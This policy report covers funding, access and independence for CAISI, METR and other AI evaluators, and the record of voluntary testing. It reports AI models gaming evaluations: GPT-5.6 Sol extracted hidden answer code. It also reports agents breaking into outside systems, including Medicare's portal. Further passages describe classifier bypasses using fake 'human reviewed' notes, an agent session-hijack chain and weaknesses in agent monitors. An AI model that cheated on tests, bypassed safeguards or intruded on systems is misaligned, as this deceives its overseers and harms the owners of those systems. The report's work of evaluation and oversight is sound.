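Congress normally funds a program in two steps. An authorization law establishes the program and sets how much Congress may give it in later years. An appropriations law then provides money that the agency can spend. An authorization of $100 million therefore gives the agency no money until Congress appropriates it. A program can also receive appropriations without an authorization law of its own, as CAISI has.

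On 25 June 2026, the House Science Committee took up Representative Jay Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, which would write CAISI into law and authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032. Obernolte called that amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He said it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required". The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported a higher amount but wanted to settle it later to avoid endangering the bill.

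The committee approved the bill 29–0. Members also added to CAISI's duties by voice vote, according to a summary by the House Science Committee Republicans, including standards for AI agents, research on how models reach their answers, and assessments of AI that carries out AI research autonomously. At the same meeting, the sponsor withdrew the money to pay for CAISI's duties.

The bill would authorize $20 million, which is less than both the $27 million that President Trump requested for 2027 and IFP's minimum. It would still make CAISI harder for a later administration to close or redirect. Like other pending bills, it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by 3 January.

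Congress has also not finished appropriations for 2027. The President requested $27 million for CAISI, made up of an $11 million base and $16 million to test frontier models faster, evaluate Chinese models and assess AI progress. The administration wrote the request before Anthropic released Mythos Preview and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which IFP describes as a large jump in autonomous cyberattack ability.

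The same request would shrink the rest of the agency. NIST slides from June 2026 show funding for its laboratory programs falling from $843.9 million in 2026 to $729.2 million, even though spending on AI would rise by $17 million. The House version would provide $725.4 million, 14 percent below 2026. The House Appropriations Committee approved it by 32 votes to 28, according to its *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* expresses general support for AI research at NIST and two other science agencies.

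Temporary government funding expires on 11 December 2026, and the final amounts for science agencies are still under negotiation, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. CAISI's share may depend on a sentence in the statement accompanying the final deal. Federal Budget IQ reports that the 2026 statement gave NIST "no less than" $55 million for AI research but gave CAISI "up to" $10 million.

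Few people argue openly that CAISI should stay this small. In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organizations asked House appropriators to raise funding for NIST and CAISI. The signers ranged from the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm to the software company Workday. OpenAI has also asked for more CAISI funding. The main obstacles seem to be that CAISI competes with everything else in a shrinking science budget and that its supporters haven't agreed on a figure.

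IFP suggests several ways to fund CAISI without a larger appropriation from Congress. NIST's leaders could move money from other laboratories, but raising CAISI's budget from $27 million to $84 million would take nearly 8 percent of the House's laboratory budget, on top of the cut already planned. The Commerce Department could use a fund for one-time expenses, which would suit new equipment better than permanent salaries. Congress could also pass the EPIC Act, which would create a foundation to collect donations for NIST from companies and charities. The donations could pay for fellowships, for example, but if AI developers donated, they would be helping to fund the agency that tests them, which would increase the risk of capture.

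### Which problems would money fix?

A larger budget would let CAISI hire more people at current salaries, but not necessarily pay each of them more, because it would need special pay rules to exceed the ordinary cap. IFP's estimate uses a salary of $195,200 for everyone, which it says is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers. Raising the full cost of 40 senior researchers from $350,000 to $500,000 each would add $6 million a year. That is about 7 percent of the equipped center's $84 million budget, but 60 percent of a $10 million budget. Even if the pay rules allowed the raises, researchers might be reluctant to join a center that has no permanent director.

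The House bill also limits how many "critical technical experts" CAISI may hire. Obernolte offered an amendment to remove the limit and withdrew that one too. With the limit in place, CAISI might have to spend part of a large funding increase on contractors and grants instead of its own specialists. Contractors can build adequate tests, but the government would lose some of the expertise whenever a contract ended.

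Ordinary computing is the easiest shortage to fix with money, since it is a small part of IFP's budget and CAISI can rent it. A secure facility would take time as well as money. Under the Federation's schedule, construction would start 12 to 18 months into the program, so if Congress provided the money in early 2027, the facility might not be working until well into 2028 or later.

Money would help less with security clearances. Staff who handle weapons data or intelligence need a background investigation that can take months, and the government generally clears only US citizens. Many good AI researchers therefore couldn't work on the most sensitive tests, whatever CAISI offered them. Working with the Energy Department, whose staff already have clearances, would help, particularly with nuclear tests.

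More money would help least with access to closed models. When a developer releases a model's weights openly, as many Chinese labs do, CAISI can download and test the model without permission. The number of these models it can examine depends largely on staff and computing power, so a larger budget would help directly. But CAISI needs the developer's permission to test a closed model before release or to examine its internals. IFP reports that the federal agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos weeks after Anthropic released it. A bigger CAISI might be more useful to developers, and some would share more as a result, but it still couldn't require them to.

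In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report for the think tank Center for a New American Security, Egan, Michaels and Withers expect voluntary sharing to become less reliable as developers have more to lose from being transparent. They want Congress to fund CAISI properly and the White House to work with CAISI on a plan for mandatory testing and information sharing in case the voluntary arrangements fall short. Doing both at once makes sense because staff who have already tested models by agreement could start mandatory tests much sooner than a new agency could.

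## What can consortia and nonprofit evaluators contribute?

Some of the testing that CAISI could do with a bigger budget already happens outside government. Nonprofit evaluators examine new models, sometimes before release, and consortia develop tests and standards that many organizations can share. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. That is about seven times what Congress appropriated for CAISI for fiscal 2026, although donors may spread the money over several years. At the Institute for Progress's estimate of $350,000 per expert per year, $71 million would pay for about 40 experts for five years.

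| Body | Who belongs to it? | Who pays? | What has it produced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Consortium | More than 280 organizations when NIST set it up | NIST runs it; members contribute expertise, data, products or models | Early drafts of technical standards |
| Partnership on AI | Companies, universities, nonprofits and media organizations; large technology companies founded it in 2016 | Companies and foundations | A 2023 framework for AI-generated media, which OpenAI, Adobe and TikTok agreed to support |
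| Frontier Model Forum | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023; Amazon and Meta joined in 2024 | Its members | A 2025 agreement to share information about vulnerabilities and threats |
| MLCommons | Technology companies and universities | Mainly its members | MLPerf, a set of speed tests that chipmakers use to compare hardware, and AILuminate, a safety test for chatbots |
| METR | No members | Donors | The model for developers' safety frameworks; tests of frontier models |
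| AVERI | No members | Donors, who had given $7.5 million by its launch in January 2026 | A scheme for grading how thorough an audit is |

The Frontier Model Forum has the narrowest membership. Developers in the Forum can tell each other things they wouldn't tell a larger group, but outsiders can't easily find out what a member has withheld. The Forum also helped create the AI Safety Fund, which gives grants to outside researchers. The Forum's four founding companies and several philanthropists started the fund in 2023 with a little over $10 million, about a seventh of what METR raised in six months.

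The most influential contribution of METR, a small nonprofit, is probably an approach it prototyped in which developers measure what their models can do and plan their safeguards around the results. By February 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI had all published safety policies, and California has since made safety frameworks compulsory for large developers. METR therefore helped design the main instrument of American frontier AI law before any legislature adopted it.

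Evaluators find specific faults too. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October 2026 METR reported similar results at OpenAI, where a METR employee had worked with someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol after its limited release in June. The model refused 66 percent of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90 percent, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. It answered 99 percent of the safe prompts correctly, so the safeguards rarely blocked harmless questions.

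### How a consortium writes a standard

NIST set up its consortium in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium. In May 2026, NIST announced that it was renaming the consortium, inviting new members and shifting the focus toward measurement, innovation and adoption. Members include Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, as well as nonprofits and state and local governments, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members*. In July, NIST expected the work to resume in earnest in August.

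One of the consortium's six task groups is working on a standard for testing whether an AI system meets its design requirements and is good enough for its intended use. The process has roughly five steps:

1. An organization sends NIST a letter offering expertise, data, products or models. NIST screens applicants and accepts them on a first-come, first-served basis.
2. The organization signs a research agreement that names every employee who will take part.
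3. Members of the task group contribute what they know about testing AI systems.
4. The group turns these contributions into a "zero draft", a preliminary standard that is as complete as possible.
5. NIST submits the draft to private standards bodies, whose committees can change it before they publish a standard.

Companies can then choose to follow the standard, and a legislature could later require them to. Drafting a voluntary standard can therefore shape later law, because lawmakers who need a technical definition often borrow an existing one.

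Members can weaken the result at two of these steps. When they pool their knowledge, a developer can offer a test that its models pass and leave out one they fail. NIST would struggle to notice, since it relies on members for much of the information. When the draft reaches a private committee, large companies can afford to send people to every meeting, while a university or a charity may manage only a few. A firm requirement to run a test can then become advice to consider running one. This can happen without bad faith, because a committee that wants broad agreement tends to settle on what most companies already do.

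A member that objected would find it hard to complain in public. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, the research agreement limits members to one approved statement about the consortium and requires them to send any opinion article to NIST for clearance. NIST presumably wants to stop companies from advertising their membership as a government endorsement, but the restrictions could also keep a nonprofit from explaining how a draft had become weaker.

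The approved statement also says that NIST does not evaluate commercial products under the consortium. The consortium can therefore help define a good test, but someone else has to run it on a particular model.

### What METR has to agree to

Like CAISI, METR needs a developer's help to examine a closed model before release. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluation reports published between March 2023 and September 2026. METR did 12 of them in partnership with the developer. The three it did without the developer's involvement all covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights are public.

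Developers have not always cooperated. In 2024 AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* corrected the common belief that METR had ongoing early access to models. METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in the first half of 2023, but seemed to have had no special access in the following year. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR also said that its first pilots were not audits. METR's terms with developers have improved a good deal since then.

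| Work | What could METR see? | What could it publish? |
|---|---|---|
| Early pilots | Some non-public models | It had no right to disclose its findings |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The final model, a version apparently without guardrails, the model's raw reasoning, and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire | A report that OpenAI had reviewed and approved |
| Anthropic's AI research, autumn 2026 | A private version of Anthropic's risk report and extensive other internal data | Its main conclusions, plus a notice of whether Anthropic had redacted anything important |

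METR (2026) published its terms with OpenAI alongside its evaluation results for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR had an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential information, and it did not change any conclusions because of their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

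The same evaluation shows why access matters. METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the answer. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400, when it discarded the attempts that involved cheating.

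METR considered none of these numbers a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, based partly on long-term trends and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. It is reassuring that METR published the problem, since a less careful tester might have reported a single number. However, when its own test failed, METR had to rely partly on the developer's figures.

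Anthropic has since gone further than OpenAI did in June. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The company began giving a METR team this access the next month, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Boero (2026) emphasized in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) points out that it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

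The first major result came on 5 November, when METR assessed how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. This is a commercial reason, but also a reasonable safety concern if faster competitors make the technology more dangerous. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what is missing.

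METR also used its new terms to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Earlier in the year, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this kind of risk was very low. This is valuable criticism from people who had seen private evidence, but Anthropic had no legal duty to act on either finding.

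Evaluators with this much access also become targets for thieves. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's model they are testing. METR still had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they did not reach any sensitive information. Protecting secrets that foreign governments want may be expensive for a small nonprofit, and a funder would have to budget for it.

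### Independent of whom?

METR does not take money from AI companies or payment for its risk assessments. In 2024 it received about $17 million through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic program housed at TED (METR, *New Support Through The Audacious Project*, 2024). Foundations, individuals and UK AISI also support it, and the European AI Office pays it for technical advice. METR's founder was once open to donations from some AI lab employees and admitted that the organization was "not immune from conflicting incentives" (Barnes, in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*). METR now refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers.

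METR still uses a large quantity of free tokens, the units in which developers sell access to their models. It uses them for its evaluations and some of its research and engineering. If a developer withdrew them, METR would have to pay for tokens or do less of this work. METR's new funding probably makes this threat less serious than it would be for a smaller group.

Critics worry more about the evaluators' connections. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) examines the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organizations that had published conditions for placing evaluators inside AI companies. Many of the twelve have drawn staff and money from a network of AI companies and charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and has funded much of the work on catastrophic AI risk. Some of the donors also invest in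 AI companies. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil companies and their investors had similar links to the groups checking on them, and argues that using a charity as an intermediary does not remove the conflict of interest.

Under a useful test in METR's conflict-of-interest policy, staff should write down any potential conflict in full and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read it would trust the assessment materially less. For instance, Paul Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation after an outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that Christiano is married to one of the lead investigators, and that METR said the appointment came after the investigation ended. Some readers would accept that answer, but others would trust the findings less, and the policy treats that loss of trust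 as a problem even if nobody did anything wrong.

The usual defense of METR's ties to frontier labs is that the field is small, and that people who have worked at those labs are the best qualified to test frontier models. This is a strong argument, because an evaluator who has never trained a large model may not know which internal records to ask for. METR's public disagreements with Anthropic are also evidence that it doesn't just approve what its friends do. But when a developer redacts most of the important evidence, the public has to rely on METR's judgment, so doubts about its independence matter more.

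Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, adds that METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR's website lists 27 technical staff apart from its leaders. If it placed six people at each of about five frontier developers, it would need 30 and would have nobody left to design tests or investigate incidents. More money could fix the shortage over time, if METR could compete with the salaries AI companies pay.

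Authority is harder to provide through funding. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom banking regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't tell its supervisors to leave. Anthropic and other companies pledged in a White House accord to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but the pledge gives METR no legal power if a company changes its mind.

Evaluators outside government are better protected from politics than a government institute is. A new commerce secretary could tell CAISI, but not METR, to stop studying loss of control. NIST's consortium is less protected because the government chooses its priorities. Even a private evaluator needs some official acceptance for its work to count. Curi found that some White House officials consider the existing groups too close to the leading AI companies, while the administration would prefer the industry to find ways to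 police itself.

### Funding, access and legal protection

METR's fundraising suggests that public money may help most outside the best-known evaluators, because donors interested in catastrophic risk already support them. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) proposes a wider network of research institutes at universities and nonprofits, with stable funding from governments and philanthropists. These institutes would also study data privacy, bias and the reliability of information. Groups without a relationship with an AI lab often can't currently get full access, so with a grant alone, many of them could test only what any customer can use.

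Governments could also collect the money from developers and let someone else distribute it. If five developers each had $20 billion in annual revenue, a levy of 0.1 percent would raise $100 million a year. ARI's proposed fund for reviewers uses the same principle. A developer could not punish a harsh evaluator by withholding its fee, but the fund's managers could do so by denying it a grant, so they would need to serve fixed terms and publish their reasons for each grant decision.

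A legal right of access would address evaluators' dependence on developers for access, which funding can't remove. The EU code tells developers to give outside evaluators appropriate access, but doesn't define "appropriate". A workable rule would have to specify which versions of a model evaluators could test, what information they would get and how long they would have. It would also have to limit who could use the right, because no developer could host 40 teams at once. Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation program for auditors, with specialty endorsements, which could be used to decide who qualifies. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit that could revoke accreditation and whose standards would need government approval.

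Their other proposals include standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties, and cooling-off periods for people moving between AI companies and audit firms. Standard terms may be the easiest to adopt. Developers negotiate access contract by contract, usually in private, and have a lot of influence over the timing, scope and publication of the results. A common contract could list the permitted reasons for a redaction. It could also let evaluators send the full report to a regulator, so that someone with legal powers could read the evidence withheld from the public.

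Researchers who work without a developer's permission need a different kind of protection. Someone who wants to know whether a chatbot will explain how to make a weapon has to ask it, and the developer may not be able to tell that person from an attacker. The Digital Insider's *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming* describes how companies' terms of use can forbid such tests, and how a company may sue the researcher or suspend their account with little explanation and no formal appeal. Losing an account can be a serious penalty for an academic who needs the model for other work.

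A safe harbor would protect good-faith researchers from these penalties. Brundage and colleagues would make it conditional on following established good practice, so that an attacker couldn't get protection just by claiming to do research. For example, a researcher might have to report a dangerous flaw to the developer privately and wait before publishing it. The safe harbor would put little burden on developers and would help people with no ties to the industry, but they could still only test models that the developer had already made available.

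## How well has voluntary testing worked?

US officials have relied on voluntary commitments and testing agreements since 2023, so there is now a record to judge. For voluntary testing to work, developers have to take part and fix the problems testers find. Outsiders also need to see some of the results, and testers must be free to report bad news.

### The 2023 White House commitments

Seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included having insiders and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behavior (red-teaming), sharing information about risks with governments and each other, and protecting unreleased model weights from theft.

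*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the commitments, such as whether a company had a program for detecting insider threats. A company got a point only if, by the end of 2024, it had published evidence that it had done what it promised. Two researchers scored each company separately. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the whole team discussed the rest.

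The 16 companies scored 53 percent on average. OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, and Apple came last with 4. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies. Scores were much higher for some promises than others.

| What the company promised | Companies with published evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
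| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Use a forum that shares information about risks | 7 |
| Share information with the government | 2 |
| Red-team for every kind of risk on the White House's list | 2 |
| Run a program to detect insider threats | 1 |

Companies did best on promises that required little of them. Every developer wants to advertise what its models can do. All 16 also got the point for joining a forum because they belonged to NIST's consortium, but Wang and colleagues found no evidence that companies used it to give the government non-public information. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, because they had agreed to let CAISI test their models.

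A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its word. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. That probably explains some of the poor results for protecting weights, where 11 companies scored zero. (The study gives the average for this commitment as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another. The individual scores it describes fit the lower figure.)

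The scoring was generous in other ways. Companies that make no audio or image models still got points for labeling AI-generated audio and images. The scorers also gave credit for a helpful step even if the company's other actions worked against it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because of its work with child-safety groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

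The 53 percent figure measures what companies disclosed, and their conduct could have been better or worse. The study also can't show whether the commitments changed anything, since companies might have done much of this anyway. Its firmest finding is that outsiders still couldn't tell whether companies had kept most of their promises, and the White House had set up no way to check. Wang and colleagues suggest that future commitments should specify what evidence would show they had been fulfilled, and that companies should publish a progress report, perhaps after six months.

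### Which developers let the government test?

Participation in testing has grown since then. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with CAISI in August 2024, which CAISI later renegotiated to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI can test models before and after release, and developers often supply versions with some or all safeguards removed. The agreements also allow experts from other agencies to take part and some testing to take place in classified facilities.

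The table compares the main US developers on the 2023 commitments, the CAISI agreements and a White House accord that several companies signed in September 2026.

| Developer | Score on the 2023 commitments | Announced testing agreement with CAISI by May 2026 | Signed the September 2026 accord? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | Yes, since 2024 | Yes |
| Anthropic | 80% | Yes, since 2024 | Yes |
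| Google | 77% | Yes, since 2026 | Yes |
| Microsoft | 73% | Yes, since 2026 | No |
| Amazon | 67% | No | No |
| Meta | 67% | No | Yes |
| xAI | Did not sign | Yes, since 2026 | Yes |

Participation is good for a voluntary scheme. The developers of the strongest American models all take part, and Meta is the main company missing. However, a developer that signs an agreement can still decide how much to share. NIST's announcement describes agreements that "enable" testing before release, but doesn't specify which models a developer has to submit, how early, or what happens if it fails to submit them.

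It is hard to detect when a company releases a model without the testing it promised. The clearest dispute so far was about publishing results. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report and published a short one about three weeks later. That August, 60 British lawmakers accused the company of breaking commitments it had made at an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. Google replied that it was honoring them.

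By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased models. The figure includes tests done after release, so it doesn't show how many models CAISI examined in time to influence a launch. Most of the tests were probably quite short. If CAISI did all 40 after signing its first agreements, it averaged about 23 a year, with a budget for about 22 staff. Even if all of them did nothing but test models, each evaluation could have taken only about one person-year of work on average.

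### What have the tests changed?

NIST expects the agreements to lead to "voluntary product improvements", but its announcement gives no examples. The best-documented examples are in accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published in September 2025.

Anthropic gave CAISI and UK AISI several versions of its safety classifiers, some before deployment. The testers found they could get past an early version by inserting false notes, such as a claim that a human had already reviewed the request. They also found a way to disguise harmful conversations that worked across many subjects. Anthropic said it redesigned the safeguards to address that whole type of attack, because a patch for one technique would not have stopped similar ones.

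OpenAI asked UK AISI to test the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. UK AISI sent more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded with engineering fixes, changes to how it enforced its policies, and extra training for its classifiers.

In another case, CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and use websites on a person's behalf. An attacker who combined them with a trick that hijacked the agent could have taken over its session and impersonated the user on other sites. OpenAI's engineers first thought other protections made the flaws harmless, but they fixed them within one business day of learning about the full attack. CAISI had early access to the product but found this problem after launch, so the testing protected later users without changing what OpenAI initially released.

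These tests led to real improvements by finding problems that the developers' own staff had missed. The ChatGPT Agent case is especially good evidence for the value of skilled public testers, because CAISI had to combine ordinary computer security with knowledge of how AI agents fail. But both companies chose which cases to describe and had a strong incentive to pick successes. In each case, the developer could fix the problem without giving up much. None of the three cases shows what a developer would do if an institute advised it to postpone an important launch by six months.

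Testing before release also missed the workaround that led to the Fable 5 order. No test can find every weakness, so one failure doesn't show the testing was poor. A better measure would be how many serious problems the institutes find, how many the developer fixes before release, and how many turn up only afterward. Nobody has published those numbers for CAISI's 40 evaluations.

### Executive Order 14409

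President Trump gave voluntary testing a more formal basis on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Much of the order concerns protecting government computers. Section 3 deals with frontier models and gives agencies 60 days to set up a process with roughly four steps:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and set a level above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
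2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on is covered. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can use it to protect critical infrastructure.

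Every step is voluntary for the developer. The order also bars using this section to require licensing or approval of new models before release. It doesn't specify what should happen if the tests find something alarming. Ten days later, the government used a different power, export controls, to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, as DiMolfetta reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (2026).

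The order's biggest limitation is that it covers models based only on their cyber capabilities. It would not cover Heron, the imaginary model that helps with dangerous pathogens, unless Heron was also very good at hacking. CAISI could still test Heron under its separate agreements.

Thirty days is also short. A May draft of the order would have allowed up to 90 days, while some people in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). If a thorough test takes eight people six weeks, agencies would need 11 or 12 people to finish it in 30 days, assuming they could divide the work neatly. Testing could continue after the 30 days if the developer agreed, because the period ends when trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does.

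The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the arrangement could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. It also notes that the order provides no new funding, and that federal systems holding sensitive details of many models would be an attractive target for hackers.

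The order also moved responsibility away from CAISI, which NIST had described in May as the industry's main point of contact in government for testing. The order never mentions CAISI. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency lead the work, and the Commerce Department is one of several bodies they consult. This makes sense for hacking tests, because the NSA knows far more about cyberattacks than CAISI does. But the NSA works in secret, which makes the results harder for anyone else to check.

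The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. If the test is badly designed, no outside expert could notice. The Federation proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, carry out an independent assessment before the agencies decide. These centers already have secure facilities and cleared staff. They don't depend on AI developers for money, but they do depend on the government, often on the same agencies whose work they would be checking. They would therefore be better at catching technical mistakes than at resisting political pressure.

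The White House had finished the testing framework by early August, and an official said it had met the deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). More than a month later, the White House still had not released it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Keeping the tests secret makes sense, because otherwise developers could train models to do well on them and attackers could learn which skills matter most. It's harder to see why the whole framework has to be secret. The public could safely know which developers take part, how long the government usually gets for testing, and what the "trusted partners" have to do to qualify. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether a developer that released a powerful model followed the process.

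### The September accord

The next voluntary arrangement followed a summer of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that each company promised to set up strong internal controls and hire an independent outside auditor to check whether the controls worked. A committee of each company's board would review the auditor's reports. The signatories added that it might make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

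The accord goes further than the 2023 commitments by letting an auditor see how a company works, which can reveal problems that outsiders reading its website can't find. The findings also go to the company's directors, who are legally responsible for it. But the auditor reports to the company that hired it, and the steps described don't include showing the results to the government or the public.

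Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. In November, the administration had still not said how it would monitor the companies, according to the Associated Press investigation that ABC News published. Unless that changes, anyone who tries to score the companies in 2028 will, like Wang and colleagues, know what the companies promised and what they chose to disclose, but not much about what they did.

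### Why did CAISI stop publishing?

CAISI used to publish some of its findings, including those from its tests of DeepSeek's models. In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly told it to stop issuing public reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). In August, members of Congress started asking why the reports had stopped. In November, the Associated Press reported that CAISI was no longer publishing its research.

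The Congressional Research Service notes that the original agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Developers may share more when they know that CAISI will keep it confidential, and a detailed report on a model's hacking skills could help criminals choose which model to use. So there is a reasonable argument for publishing less than CAISI did before.

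However, secrecy removes the main pressure on a developer to act on the findings. CAISI can't order a fix. If it also can't tell anyone that a developer ignored its advice, the developer risks little by ignoring it, unless officials threaten to use some other power. After each model's release, CAISI could publish a short notice giving the dates of testing, the areas tested, and whether the developer had fixed any serious problems. This would avoid most of the security problem because the notice would tell an attacker very little.

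### Does CAISI still work independently?

CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. The administration hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the director of NIST took over temporarily. Officials said that Fall's appointment had always been interim and that they expected to name a successor within weeks (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). CAISI still had no permanent director when the Associated Press published its investigation on 8 November.

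The investigation's main finding was that the White House's influence over CAISI had grown. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center.

Some critics see this as a step toward capture. They fear that political staff could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry, and that decisions about cyberattacks or biological weapons could become political. Others think CAISI could benefit. A small center with a temporary head has little influence inside the Commerce Department, and direct access to the White House might bring it more attention and perhaps more funding.

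A president who cares about CAISI's work may be more willing both to fund it and to interfere with it. Nobody has produced an example of the White House changing a finding. But with publication halted, outsiders would have little chance of spotting one, so the lack of examples isn't very reassuring. The arrangement would be easier to defend if the White House supported CAISI openly, put the reporting line in writing and let CAISI's scientists publish again.

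The White House has also asked that US agencies test new models before UK AISI sees them. The US government can reasonably want the first look at an American model that might be able to break into its systems, but testing in that order would weaken a useful second check. UK AISI is much better funded than CAISI, and American officials can't tell it what to conclude.

The order of testing matters most when time is short. Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 March and plans to give it to trusted partners on 31 March. If US agencies use all 30 days and UK AISI has to wait for them to finish, UK AISI first sees the model on the day the partners get it. The developer can then postpone the launch or let UK AISI test a model that other organizations are already using. A company racing its competitors will often choose not to postpone. Testing by UK AISI and the US agencies at the same time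 would avoid the delay, and each could find things the other had missed.

### The Medicare breach

Even a well-run test before release would not have covered an incident in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent got into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. No customer had used the agent, which was internal and lacked the usual safeguards. Emails and texts that a minister later released to parliament show what happened, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

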